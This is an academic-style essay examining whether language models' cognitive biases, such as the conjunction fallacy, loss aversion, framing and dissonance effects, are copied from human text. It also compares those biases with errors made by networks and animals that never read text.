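A network that predicted text perfectly would give each continuation a probability equal to how often it occurs. If 85 percent of the people in the text choose the feminist bank teller, 85 percent of the answers drawn from this network will also commit the conjunction fallacy, even though no network could have predicted the text better. The error might belong to the people who wrote the text, to the character whose answer the network is writing, or to the network.

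A perfect predictor would also reproduce differences between speakers. For example, when people rated each statement about Linda separately, graduate students trained in statistics broke the conjunction rule much less often than undergraduates did. An error that belongs to the character should disappear when the network writes as a character who would not make it, while an error that belongs to the network should remain.

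### Playing the part of someone who is biased

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing a chatbot as playing a part. They distinguish the simulator, which is the pretrained network and the software that samples its tokens, from the characters it produces. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, though a character can appear to have both.

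Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object has to stick with it, but a chatbot need not have chosen one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. They conclude that the network keeps a range of possible characters open in the same way, and that each new line of the conversation narrows the range.

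The role-play account also covers false statements. A chatbot whose training text ends before the 2022 football World Cup may say that France are the champions. A person who said so would be sincerely mistaken, but on this account the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. A novelist can write a superstitious character without being superstitious, and similarly a network that picks the feminist bank teller might be playing someone who commits the conjunction fallacy.

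Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, partly tested this question by giving models classic psychology experiments in two forms, one that named the experiment in the prompt and one that presented the same task as routine work. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the task was presented as routine work, but it did so in 83 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the correct length. Two Llama models almost never followed the group in either form.

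Bose found a similar pattern for framing, which he tested only on gpt-oss-120B. The model chose the sure option 2 percentage points more often for gains than for losses when the prompt did not name the experiment, and 62 points more often when it did. On an invented scenario, naming the experiment raised the difference to 79 points. If the model had been repeating the percentages from Tversky and Kahneman's article, the effect should have been larger on the original story. It seems instead to have followed the general pattern expected in a framing experiment. When the prompt also described the model as sceptical and independent-minded, the effect reversed.

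The model seems to produce these errors on request, as if playing a role. But the name of an experiment may also work as an instruction, since "conformity" is a fairly clear cue for how to behave. Bose suggests giving an experiment the wrong name to see whether the model shows the named bias or the one the task would normally induce. He also had only one original and one invented framing scenario, so the difference between 62 and 79 points may come from those particular scenarios.

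Anchoring did not depend on the name. The anchor had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but when Bose asked about invented quantities, the model's estimates were nearly equal to the anchor in both forms. The model therefore did not need a cue to imitate an anchored person. Its estimates may not have been biased, though, because the anchor was the only information it had about the quantity.

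Role play is a weaker excuse for bias in a finished chatbot than in a pretrained network, because developers train the chatbot to play much the same assistant in every conversation, and people consult that assistant. A patient who gets biased advice is no better off if the bias belongs to the character rather than the network. Shanahan and colleagues similarly concede that once role play has real effects, as when software can send emails or use other tools, the distinction between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot".

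### Errors that better prediction makes worse

A language model makes some errors because it has learned its training text badly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3 answering "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. The training text doesn't make that answer likely, so a model that predicts the text better should make fewer such errors. Other false answers are likely continuations of the training text because many people believe them. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods, and a better predictor should produce more of them.

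TruthfulQA tests language models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. One question is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The answer from the smallest version of GPT-3 was that a mirror is a piece of glass and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The answer from the largest version was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful. The best model tested gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant.

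Lin and colleagues had removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which could have made that model look worse than its smaller versions. But the trend also appeared in models they had not used for this filtering. Larger models also did better on questions with the same grammar that did not involve a misconception, as one would expect if the misconceptions caused the trend.

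These are old models, and some released soon afterwards did better. Similarly, the tempting errors in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests grew more common in larger models, then largely disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4. The later stages of training can evidently suppress an error that training on prediction alone would encourage.

However, an imitative falsehood can be a single memorised sentence, while a bias has to carry over to new cases. A model could repeat the line about mirrors without having any other superstition. To copy the conjunction fallacy, it would have to learn something more general than the answer to the Linda problem, because it would have to commit the fallacy about people and events that don't appear in its training text.

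### Copying from the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models adopt preferences described to them. They ran four studies on ChatGPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They began with two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the model that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas and so on. The model then chose between a lottery, with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and a sure amount in one of the currencies.

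When the sure amount was 10, 37.5 percent of the runs followed the reported preference, taking the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was only 5, half what the lottery was worth, 17 percent still did. This need not be an error, because people may have had a good reason to prefer Tenits.

In the second study, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who thought the currencies equal would choose the 12, so this preference is not evidence that people like one currency more than the other. The models favoured Tenits about as much as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as copying without logic, but the prompt introduced the choices with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A human reader might well conclude that the examples were meant to show a preference for Tenits, and the study did not test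 this with people.

The other two studies were about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models could accept or reject a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them some other amount. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated the weight on losses, λ, from the point at which a model began to refuse. If it accepted a possible loss of $4 but rejected one of $5, then

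λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

so that losses counted about a third more than gains. A λ of 1 would mean equal weight.

In the third study, the prompt described an invented experiment whose participants either avoided losses or took chances. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 when the participants avoided losses and about 0.93 when they took chances. ChatGPT's changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference, though anyone treating the results as evidence should have found the larger sample much more persuasive. When ChatGPT had to answer about all the coin tosses together, the reported results affected its answers only where the possible gain and loss were equal.

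In their fourth study, Yechiam and Tarabeih put the summary of a real paper in the prompt. One paper reported a λ of 1.96 in people, and ChatGPT's λ after reading the summary was 1.79. Another reported 1.07, and ChatGPT's was 1.04. Qwen's λ was also higher after the first paper than after the second, but the difference was much smaller (1.17 and 1.05). Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because models adopt the biases it describes.

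But the prompt in this study told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". If a model is told to rely only on a paper about loss-averse people and is then asked whether it would accept a bet, it may reasonably interpret the question as a request to answer as those people would. The result could therefore come from following the instruction. The third study doesn't have this problem because its prompt did not include this instruction.

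All four studies also changed the prompt and left the training alone, so they show how a model responds to text in its prompt, which may differ from how its training text affects it. The fourth study's comparison condition is more informative about training. With no paper in the prompt, ChatGPT's λ was only 1.09. Psychologists and economists have written about strong loss aversion since the 1970s, and much of that writing is online. If training on text about a bias were enough to produce it, ChatGPT should have been more loss-averse.

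### Which stage of training the errors come from

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions that had been through instruction tuning, and in one case also training on human feedback. It found that biases were clearer in the tuned versions. If models simply absorbed biases from text, we might expect them to be clearest straight after pretraining.

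One of their tests measured the certainty effect. In the first question, the options are a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second question multiplies both chances by four, so the options are an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. That change cannot affect which option has the higher expected utility, but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The bias score is the share of answers that choose the $3,000 in the second question minus the share that do so in the first.

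Another test was for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion but is invalid. Here the score is how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when the conclusion's believability points to the right answer than when the argument is about made-up things. The table gives each score before and after the later training.

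| Bias | T5 and Flan-T5 | GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 | Mistral and Mistral-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty effect | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

The results were mixed for a third bias, the decoy effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when someone adds a similar but worse one.

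A low score before tuning doesn't prove that a model was free of bias. A pretrained model that calls every argument valid scores zero on both kinds of belief bias, because it gives the same answer whatever the conclusion. Instruction tuning may have created the biases, or it may have revealed an existing tendency by making the models able to do the task.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to decide between these explanations by swapping the tuning data of two models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion). They tuned each model separately on two instruction sets: Tulu-2, which contains conversations with an assistant, and Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, because chance differences in training can also change a model's biases. They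 then scored each tuned model on 32 biases, using test items from Malberg and colleagues for 30 of them.

If biases came from the instruction data, models tuned on the same set should have had similar lists. If they came from pretraining, models with the same starting point should have. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

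where a is its average distance from the models in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. The average was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

Grouping the models by pretraining fit better than grouping them by instruction data, but the fit was still weak, with a silhouette score of 0.104 out of a maximum of 1. Models with different pretraining were only about 12 percent further apart than models with the same pretraining, and the difference for instruction data was about 4 percent. Much of the variation followed neither pretraining nor instruction data.

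The two base models also differed in architecture and size as well as in their text, so "pretraining" here covers everything that was settled before tuning. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters during tuning, which might have limited how far tuning could move a model. A check on models that other people had fully tuned helps with both worries. These were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which have much more similar architectures, and they also grouped by pretraining. But this still does not show which part of pretraining was responsible, let alone that it was people's errors in the text.

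### When later training reverses an error

Commercial developers do much more to a model after pretraining than tune it on a set of instructions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared pretrained models with the finished chat versions that their developers released. They described 60 situations, such as someone about to take an exam, and asked in separate prompts for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one. They then calculated

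skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

with probabilities in percent. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance of passing the exam and a 40 percent chance of failing it. Its skew is 70 − 60 = +10, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic.

The name is misleading because the formula is the same as P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which treats both outcomes alike. Someone who was certain of passing every exam, and gave 100 percent to passing and 0 to failing, would have a skew of zero. A positive skew means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. GPT-5.4-mini's average answers, for example, were about 57 percent for good outcomes and 56 percent for bad ones, which is a systematic failure of coherence rather than optimism.

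Comparing pretrained and finished models is still useful because each pair shares the same text and architecture. The table shows some of the eleven pairs.

| Model | Skew after pretraining | Skew of the chat version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |

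Later training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Some of the pretrained models often failed to give a usable answer. The pretrained Llama-3.1-70B gave one only about 60 percent of the time, so its original skew is uncertain. But the shifts in the Llama family were between 15 and 41 points, and the skew changed sign in a few models. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Alibaba's training put more weight on truthfulness and Meta's on helpfulness, though they have not tested this.

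These results are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who used two fairly ordinary instruction sets and looked at many biases together. Pretraining may determine much of a model's overall pattern of biases, while a developer's full programme of later training can reverse one particular error. The reversed error is not simply a copy of what people wrote, but it could still have a human source, since later training often rewards answers that people prefer.

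### Errors that nobody seems to have written down

Models also make mistakes that people do not. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that most of the wrong answers from their seven models were not the typical human ones. In Cheung and colleagues' study, a rewording that did not sway people reversed the models' moral advice. A model that copies human biases can also make errors of its own, so these errors do not show that the human-like ones come from somewhere other than human text.

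A model may also pick up only a weak form of a bias from text. *Davinci the Dualist* reports that people think thoughts are less likely than other traits to show up in the brain, as if minds were separate from bodies. GPT-3 shared this tendency, but the effect was about six times larger in people. However, most of GPT-3's answers were close to chance, so its effect may have been smaller simply because the model was bad at the task.

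The most discussed case against copying is about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. In a standard experiment, people write an essay for a view they don't hold, and their own opinion then moves towards that view. It moves more, or only, if they believe they chose to write the essay. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin on four seven-point scales after an instruction to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions".

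The model's ratings moved towards the view in the essay. This alone would not be surprising, since a network that predicts text tends to continue in the tone of what came before. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran 900 more conversations. In half, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them, which is how psychologists give human participants the impression of a choice. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations.

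| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

When the model had a choice, the shift was about a third larger in both directions, measured from the neutral essay in the same column. Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the effect. They call the effect "emergent mimicry" of people and say that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a self, but they do not claim that it is conscious. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, Lehr argued that simple copying was an unlikely explanation because dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" the way prejudice against groups is.

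Lehr and colleagues describe the effects as enormous by human standards, but they measured the effects relative to the spread between answers. Repeated runs of one model probably differ less than people do, which would make the same shift look larger.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study but had the user supply the essay in some conversations, so the model had not written anything that could conflict with its attitudes. The ratings still moved towards the essay. Cummins and colleagues concluded that the model was responding to the text in the conversation, whoever had written it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they themselves had claimed only mimicry, and offered new data against the criticism.

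Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiment explains the shift under orders better than the extra shift that comes with choice. They also argue that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's answers unpredictably, and that offering a choice may be one such change.

Accurate prediction is another possible explanation. A freely chosen essay is better evidence of what its writer thinks than one written under orders. Suppose that half of all writers like Putin. When they are free to choose but told that a positive essay would be more useful, 90 percent of those who like him write one, and so do 60 percent of the others. The chance that someone who wrote a positive essay likes him is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If everyone had been ordered to write one, it would be 50 percent. These figures are invented, but any network that predicts what a writer will say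 next should give more weight to a chosen essay than to an ordered one.

On this account, GPT-4o would be inferring what sort of character it is playing. It could do so without feeling discomfort, having a self, or having copied the effect from descriptions of dissonance. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people similarly infer their own attitudes from what they have done. GPT-4o's answer is still a mistake by the standard of the prompt, which called for an assessment of Putin based on broad knowledge, because the model's knowledge was the same in every condition.

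The model would also be making the inference itself, even though it learned to do so by predicting human text. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff make a general objection to dismissing models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which capacity they lack. Knowing that training rewards prediction doesn't tell us what a network has to learn in order to predict well.

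### People learn errors from each other too

Suppose a child hears from her grandmother that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and believes it. The superstition is now the child's own, even though she learned it from someone else. If people's biases can also be their own when they acquired them from others, then the fact that a machine's bias came from human text isn't enough to show that the bias isn't the machine's own.

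A child who learns from her grandmother that breaking a mirror brings bad luck believes it, unlike an actor who says the same line on stage. She worries when she breaks a mirror at home, and she may extend the idea to cases her grandmother never mentioned, such as a cracked window. Comparable evidence that a bias is a model's own would be an error that appears when nobody has asked the model to play a part, carries over to unfamiliar subjects, and affects what the model does as well as what it says.

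Many bias tests cannot supply this evidence. Malberg and colleagues' anchoring item, for example, assigns the model the role of a marketing manager, so a biased answer might be a fair portrayal of a manager. The search agents that Xiao and Yu tested are a better case. Their task involved invented people and events, and the order of the documents affected their answers. Nothing in such a task obviously calls for portraying a biased person. The framing effect in Bose's experiment is a much weaker case, because it vanished when the prompt no longer named the experiment.

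This reply addresses whether the bias is the machine's own, but it does not show that the bias has the same origin in people and machines. Lehr and colleagues mention studies that found consistency effects in animals without language, so people probably don't acquire those effects only from what others say or write. A model might develop its own bias of this kind in a way that no human did.

### Training on text without the bias

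The direct test of copying would be to train the same network from scratch on different texts, then tune each version in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered such a design but rejected it as too costly. Smaller networks would be cheaper to train, but we would learn little from their errors if they couldn't understand the questions.

Researchers would also have to remove the bias from the text. Descriptions of the Linda problem are fairly easy to find and delete, but it is much harder to find every sports column that makes a detailed story of how a team will win sound likelier than the win itself. Researchers could therefore train one copy of the model on the full text, a second on text with the psychology removed, and a third on text with the everyday examples removed as well. They could train a fourth after deleting the same amount of unrelated text, to check whether losing data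 matters by itself.

If the conjunction fallacy disappeared in the second copy, the model had probably learned it from accounts of the experiments. If it disappeared only in the third, it more likely came from ordinary human reasoning. If it survived in every copy, an imperfect clean-up would leave some doubt about its source.

Adding an error to the training text would be easier than removing one. Researchers could write text in which invented people make a mistake that real people don't, such as guessing too low after seeing a high number, and vary the share of invented people who make it from 15 to 85 percent. A model that predicts well should match that share when it continues the same kind of text. The important test would come after tuning, when the model answers as an assistant on subjects that the added text never mentioned. If it guessed too low after high numbers there too, the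 copied error would have become a general habit of the model.

Researchers could test this more easily with existing models by having one answer the same new conjunction problem as an undergraduate character, as a statistician and as the ordinary assistant. If only the undergraduate committed the fallacy, the model would be portraying the error accurately. If all three committed it equally often, the model would be portraying the statistician inaccurately, and statisticians' writing would not explain the error.

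## Do agents that never read human text make the same errors?

If an agent that has never learned from human language makes an error that people make, it cannot have copied the error from that language. The cause may be the problem itself, or a limit that the agent shares with people. Researchers have looked for such errors in animals and in neural networks trained only on numbers, coin tosses or rewards. These agents can't attempt the Linda problem, which has to be put in words, but researchers can give them other tests that people get wrong.

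### Monkeys that trade

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos tested capuchin monkeys for loss aversion. They taught the monkeys to swap tokens for food and let them choose between two experimenters. One showed one piece of food and handed it over. The other showed two pieces, took one away and handed over the other. The monkeys got one piece either way, but they chose the first experimenter in roughly four trades out of five. Chen and colleagues concluded that monkeys, like people, judge what they get against a reference point and dislike losing something they have seen on offer.

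Silberberg and colleagues (2008) offered a simpler explanation in *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*. Taking a piece away takes time, so the monkeys waited longer for food from the second experimenter. In the team's own experiments with monkeys and people, aversion to delay explained the results at least as well as aversion to loss.

Even if capuchins are loss-averse, they may have inherited the tendency from an ancestor they share with us. That would show that loss aversion does not need language, but not that it arises independently in a different kind of agent, such as a neural network, that has no such ancestor.

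### A network that learns what to ignore

People make opposite errors when they combine a base rate with evidence. In the engineer experiment, they ignored the proportion of engineers in the group. In older experiments by the psychologist Ward Edwards, people saw poker chips drawn from a bag and judged whether the bag was mostly red or mostly blue. They knew the proportions in each kind of bag, but they revised their judgments less than Bayes' rule requires.

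Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, describes both errors with a modified form of Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses it comes to

odds after the evidence = (odds before)ᵃ × (strength of the evidence)ᵇ

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule sets a and b to 1. Suppose that 30 percent of bags are mostly red, that these hold 70 percent red chips, and that the other bags hold 30 percent. After one red chip, the probability that the bag is mostly red should be 50 percent. Someone who gives the evidence too little weight, with b at 0.5, will say 40 percent. Someone who gives the base rate too little weight, with a at 0.5, will say 60 percent.

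The formula doesn't explain why people make one error in one setting and the opposite error in another. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, proposed that people do not work out each answer from scratch but learn a shortcut from problems to answers. They modelled the shortcut as a neural network that takes in the details of a problem and gives a probability for each hypothesis h. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the problems that the network meets:

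Σ Q(h) ln [Q(h) / P(h given the data)]

Here Q is the network's probability and P is the one that Bayes' rule gives. P(h given the data) is the base rate of h times the probability of the data under h, divided by a number that the network cannot affect. Training can therefore use the product alone, without people's answers or the correct ones.

A network of limited capacity can't be accurate on every problem, so training makes it most accurate on the common ones. Suppose the base rates in its training problems are all between 45 and 55 percent, while the evidence always favours one hypothesis by nine to one. Ignoring the base rate then causes very little error. With a base rate of 55 percent, the right answer is 92 percent, and the evidence alone gives 90. But if the network is later given a problem with a base rate of 10 percent, the right answer is 50 percent and its answer will still be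 close to 90. Training with informative base rates and weak evidence should produce the opposite error.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this prediction on people. According to the summary in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), participants who repeatedly saw strong evidence and uninformative base rates learned to ignore the base rates, then made errors on problems where the base rates mattered. Participants with the opposite training made the opposite error. This is better evidence than a match on one famous problem, because the theory predicted which training would cause which error.

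### Heuristics that nobody programmed

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network would discover heuristics by itself. Their example is a choice between two films. Film A has the higher rating on a website you trust, while film B has a director you know and has won an Oscar. Take-the-best favours A if the rating is the most reliable attribute. Weighting every attribute equally favours B by two points to one.

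The study used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related problems so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Here, the problems were comparisons between two options with several attributes. The network had no built-in heuristics, and training rewarded accurate choices but penalised the use of computational resources.

The network learned different strategies depending on the information it was given about the attributes. If it was given their ranking by importance, it decided by the top one alone. If it was given only the information that each attribute counted in an option's favour, it weighted them equally. If it was given neither, it estimated a separate weight for each. In three experiments with people, the vast majority of participants used a heuristic where, according to the theory, it was the best use of limited resources.

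Each heuristic makes predictable mistakes when the information it ignores matters, and the network arrived at both without any human example to follow.

### Why tails seems due

After a run of heads, many people expect tails, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. People who try to write random sequences also switch between heads and tails too often. Sun, O'Reilly and colleagues (2015), in *Latent structure in random sequences drives neural learning toward a rational bias*, traced this to a real property of coin tosses.

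In a long sequence, heads followed by heads is exactly as common as heads followed by tails. But the average wait for the first appearance is different. For heads then tails, you wait two tosses on average for a head and another two for a tail, which makes four. For two heads in a row, you wait two tosses for a head and then toss again, and half the time you get tails and have to start over. If W is the average wait, then

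W = 2 + 1 + ½W

so W is six tosses. Repetitions come in bunches, because three heads in a row contain two pairs of heads, and the gaps between the bunches are longer.

Sun and colleagues trained a simple network on 10,000 tosses of a fair coin to predict the next toss from the current one and a trace of earlier ones. They ran 1,000 more tosses and sorted the network's internal units by the pairs of tosses they responded to. The network had 0.70 times as many units for repetitions as for alternations. This ratio corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + 0.70), or about 0.59, that the next toss will differ from the last, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 in studies of people. Sun and Wang, in *A Minimal Neural Network Model of The Gambler's Fallacy*, later found a similar bias in a network of only eight neurons.

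The network's ratio also fitted a much larger set of human data. An existing model of how people make up random sequences has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly they avoid repetition. The network's ratio implies a value of 0.51, which also best fitted the sequences of 20,099 people in a radio experiment. The match is less striking because Sun and colleagues had first added a term to the model. The best value for the original version was about 0.60.

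The researchers themselves also turned a count of units into a probability. An imbalance among internal units is not by itself a false belief about the next toss, and the waiting times do not justify such a belief. After a head, tails still comes up half the time, so a gambler gains no advantage by betting on it.

People may be subject to the same effect because they see so few tosses at once. *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?* attributes any bias they show to their limited experience of random outcomes. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of never seeing four heads in a row is 52 percent, while the chance of never seeing three heads followed by a tail is only 25 percent. Someone who has mostly watched short sequences has good reason to find four heads in a row unusual.

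### Learning more from wins than from losses

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, compared a language model, people and a network without text on the same kind of task. The player visits four casinos 24 times each. Every casino has two slot machines that pay 50 cents or nothing, and the player sees only what the chosen machine pays. To describe how players learn, the researchers fitted this formula to their choices:

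new value = old value + α × (payout − old value)

They allowed the learning rate, α, to differ between payouts that were better than expected and payouts that were worse. In people, α is higher for the better payouts. In an early version of Claude the difference was extreme, with α at 0.87 for better payouts and 0.10 for worse ones. If the model first valued a machine at 25 cents, a win would raise the value to about 47 cents, and a loss straight afterwards would lower it only to 42.

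When the prompt also gave the payout of the machine Claude had not chosen, the asymmetry reversed, and Claude learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. Claude learned equally from wins and losses when the prompt said that someone else had played. Earlier studies had found the same in people.

Claude could have learned these effects from text, so Schubert and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, on slot machines alone. Each training episode used new random odds, and training adjusted the network to increase its total winnings. The trained network showed all three effects and earned more than Claude or the human players.

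Since the best player had the asymmetry, Schubert and colleagues suggest that it may be a rational response to the task. It might help because a player who reacts strongly to every loss will often abandon a good machine after a little bad luck.

But the learning rates may not reflect the network's actual estimates. Training of this kind is known to bring a network close to the best possible Bayesian play, and a Bayesian player's estimates aren't optimistic. The rates come from fitting a simple formula to choices, so a player who sticks with a machine for some other reason could look like one who discounts losses. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process might explain the pattern. They also leave open whether language models keep the asymmetry in tasks where it loses money, as people sometimes do. If they do, that would be much stronger evidence of a bias.

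### The argument from convergence

Networks that never read text can also reproduce human errors of perception. People's perceptual estimates sometimes shift towards what they expect and sometimes away from it. The network in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) developed both effects after training only on striped patches of varying uncertainty, though nobody had built probabilities into it by hand.

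Results like these seem to support an argument that Ishita Dasgupta and another group of colleagues made in 2022, when they gave Wason's card task to Chinchilla, and that Thorstad takes up in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. The argument is that it would be much more surprising for radically different agents to make the same mistake than to find the same correct solution. So if people and machines agree on an answer that psychologists call wrong, the psychologists may have misjudged the problem.

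How strongly two agents' agreement supports an answer depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each agent has a 60 percent chance of giving a certain answer if that answer is right, and a 10 percent chance if it is wrong. One agent's giving the answer then favours its being right by 6 to 1. If two independent agents give it, the ratio is 36 to 1. If the second agent copied the first, the ratio is still 6 to 1. If a shared limitation leads both agents to the same wrong answer 30 percent of the time, their agreement favours the answer by only 36 to 30, which is very weak evidence.

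Language models fail the independence requirement because they learned from text that people wrote. Chinchilla's agreement with Wason's participants therefore adds little to what the participants had already shown. Networks trained on coin tosses or slot machines do better, but they aren't fully independent either. Researchers built most of them to explain human behaviour, and a paper reporting a network without the gambler's fallacy would have been much less interesting. This is less of a concern for Sun and colleagues, who found the bias over a wide range of settings, and for Dasgupta and colleagues, who predicted new human errors as well as matching old ones.

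Shared limits are a bigger problem. The network that ignored base rates did so because it lacked the capacity to handle every problem, and people may ignore them for the same reason. Too little practice could have a similar effect. People and monkeys both fell somewhat short of the best strategy in one visual task. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* suggests insufficient training as a possible cause, because its networks also did worse when trained on fewer trials.

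Damage to a network can also produce the same error. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) describes a network that stores base rates in its connections. Disrupting those connections pushes the stored base rates towards equality, and the network then neglects them as people do, but this is not evidence that neglecting base rates is correct.

When artificial agents and people converge on an answer, that may also justify it as an answer to a different question from the one the experimenter asked. Ignoring base rates was close to the best policy for a small network trained on problems where they were uninformative, but it gave the wrong answer to a later problem with a base rate of 10 percent. Agreement between such a network and people would show at most that both have habits suited to the problems they usually meet, which would justify those habits by the standard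 of resource rationality.

One way to tell these cases apart is to remove the limit and see whether the error disappears. Base-rate neglect should disappear if Dasgupta and colleagues' network becomes large enough to handle every kind of problem. The asymmetry in learning looks different, since the transformer that showed it already played better than people did.

### Which limits do people and machines share?

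Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that much of the character of human thought comes from limits on time, computation and communication. A person has less than a million hours to learn, one brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into another brain.

Machines need not share these limits. Griffiths estimates that reading GPT-3's training text aloud would take more than 5,000 years. The fastest human methods for solving a Rubik's cube take about 50 moves because people work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. A computer with an enormous table of solutions never needs more than 20. Developers can also copy what one machine has learned directly into another.

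Griffiths is writing about abilities, but his reasoning also applies to errors. If a bias comes from a human limit, it should fade in a machine that lacks the limit. For example, if people find four heads in a row strange because they see only short sequences, a machine that takes in hundreds of tosses at once should not, because that run, like any other pattern of four, almost always appears in 200 tosses. But more experience may not be enough, since Sun and colleagues' network saw 10,000 tosses, far more than most people ever watch, and was still biased. How an agent combines recent events may matter more than how many it has seen.

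Errors that come from scarce computation should likewise shrink in larger models, or in models that reason for longer. But a language model has to answer a far wider range of questions than a network trained on bags of chips, so it may still have little capacity for any one kind. For example, anchoring did not reliably shrink when Kraishan's models reasoned for longer.

The slot-machine players had to choose on the basis of a few random payouts, a limit that more computing power cannot remove. Not seeing the other machine's payout can't fully explain the asymmetry, because it persisted in another form when players saw both payouts. If the asymmetry is a good way of coping with chance, we should expect it in future machines as much as in people.

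Machines' biases could do more harm than people's because machines are easy to copy. People learn from different experiences, so when many of them judge the same risk, some of their errors may cancel out. Copies of one model share the same training, so if they learned to ignore base rates, combining their judgments would not cancel out that error.

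## Does the same pattern of error mean the same process?

Two agents can make the same errors under the same conditions and reach their answers in different ways. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

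Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, because a customer should owe the same total whatever order the goods arrive in. At the algorithmic level, one register might add decimal digits from right to left while another works in binary. At the implementational level, one might use gears and another transistors. A customer who sees only the total cannot tell which algorithm or hardware produced it.

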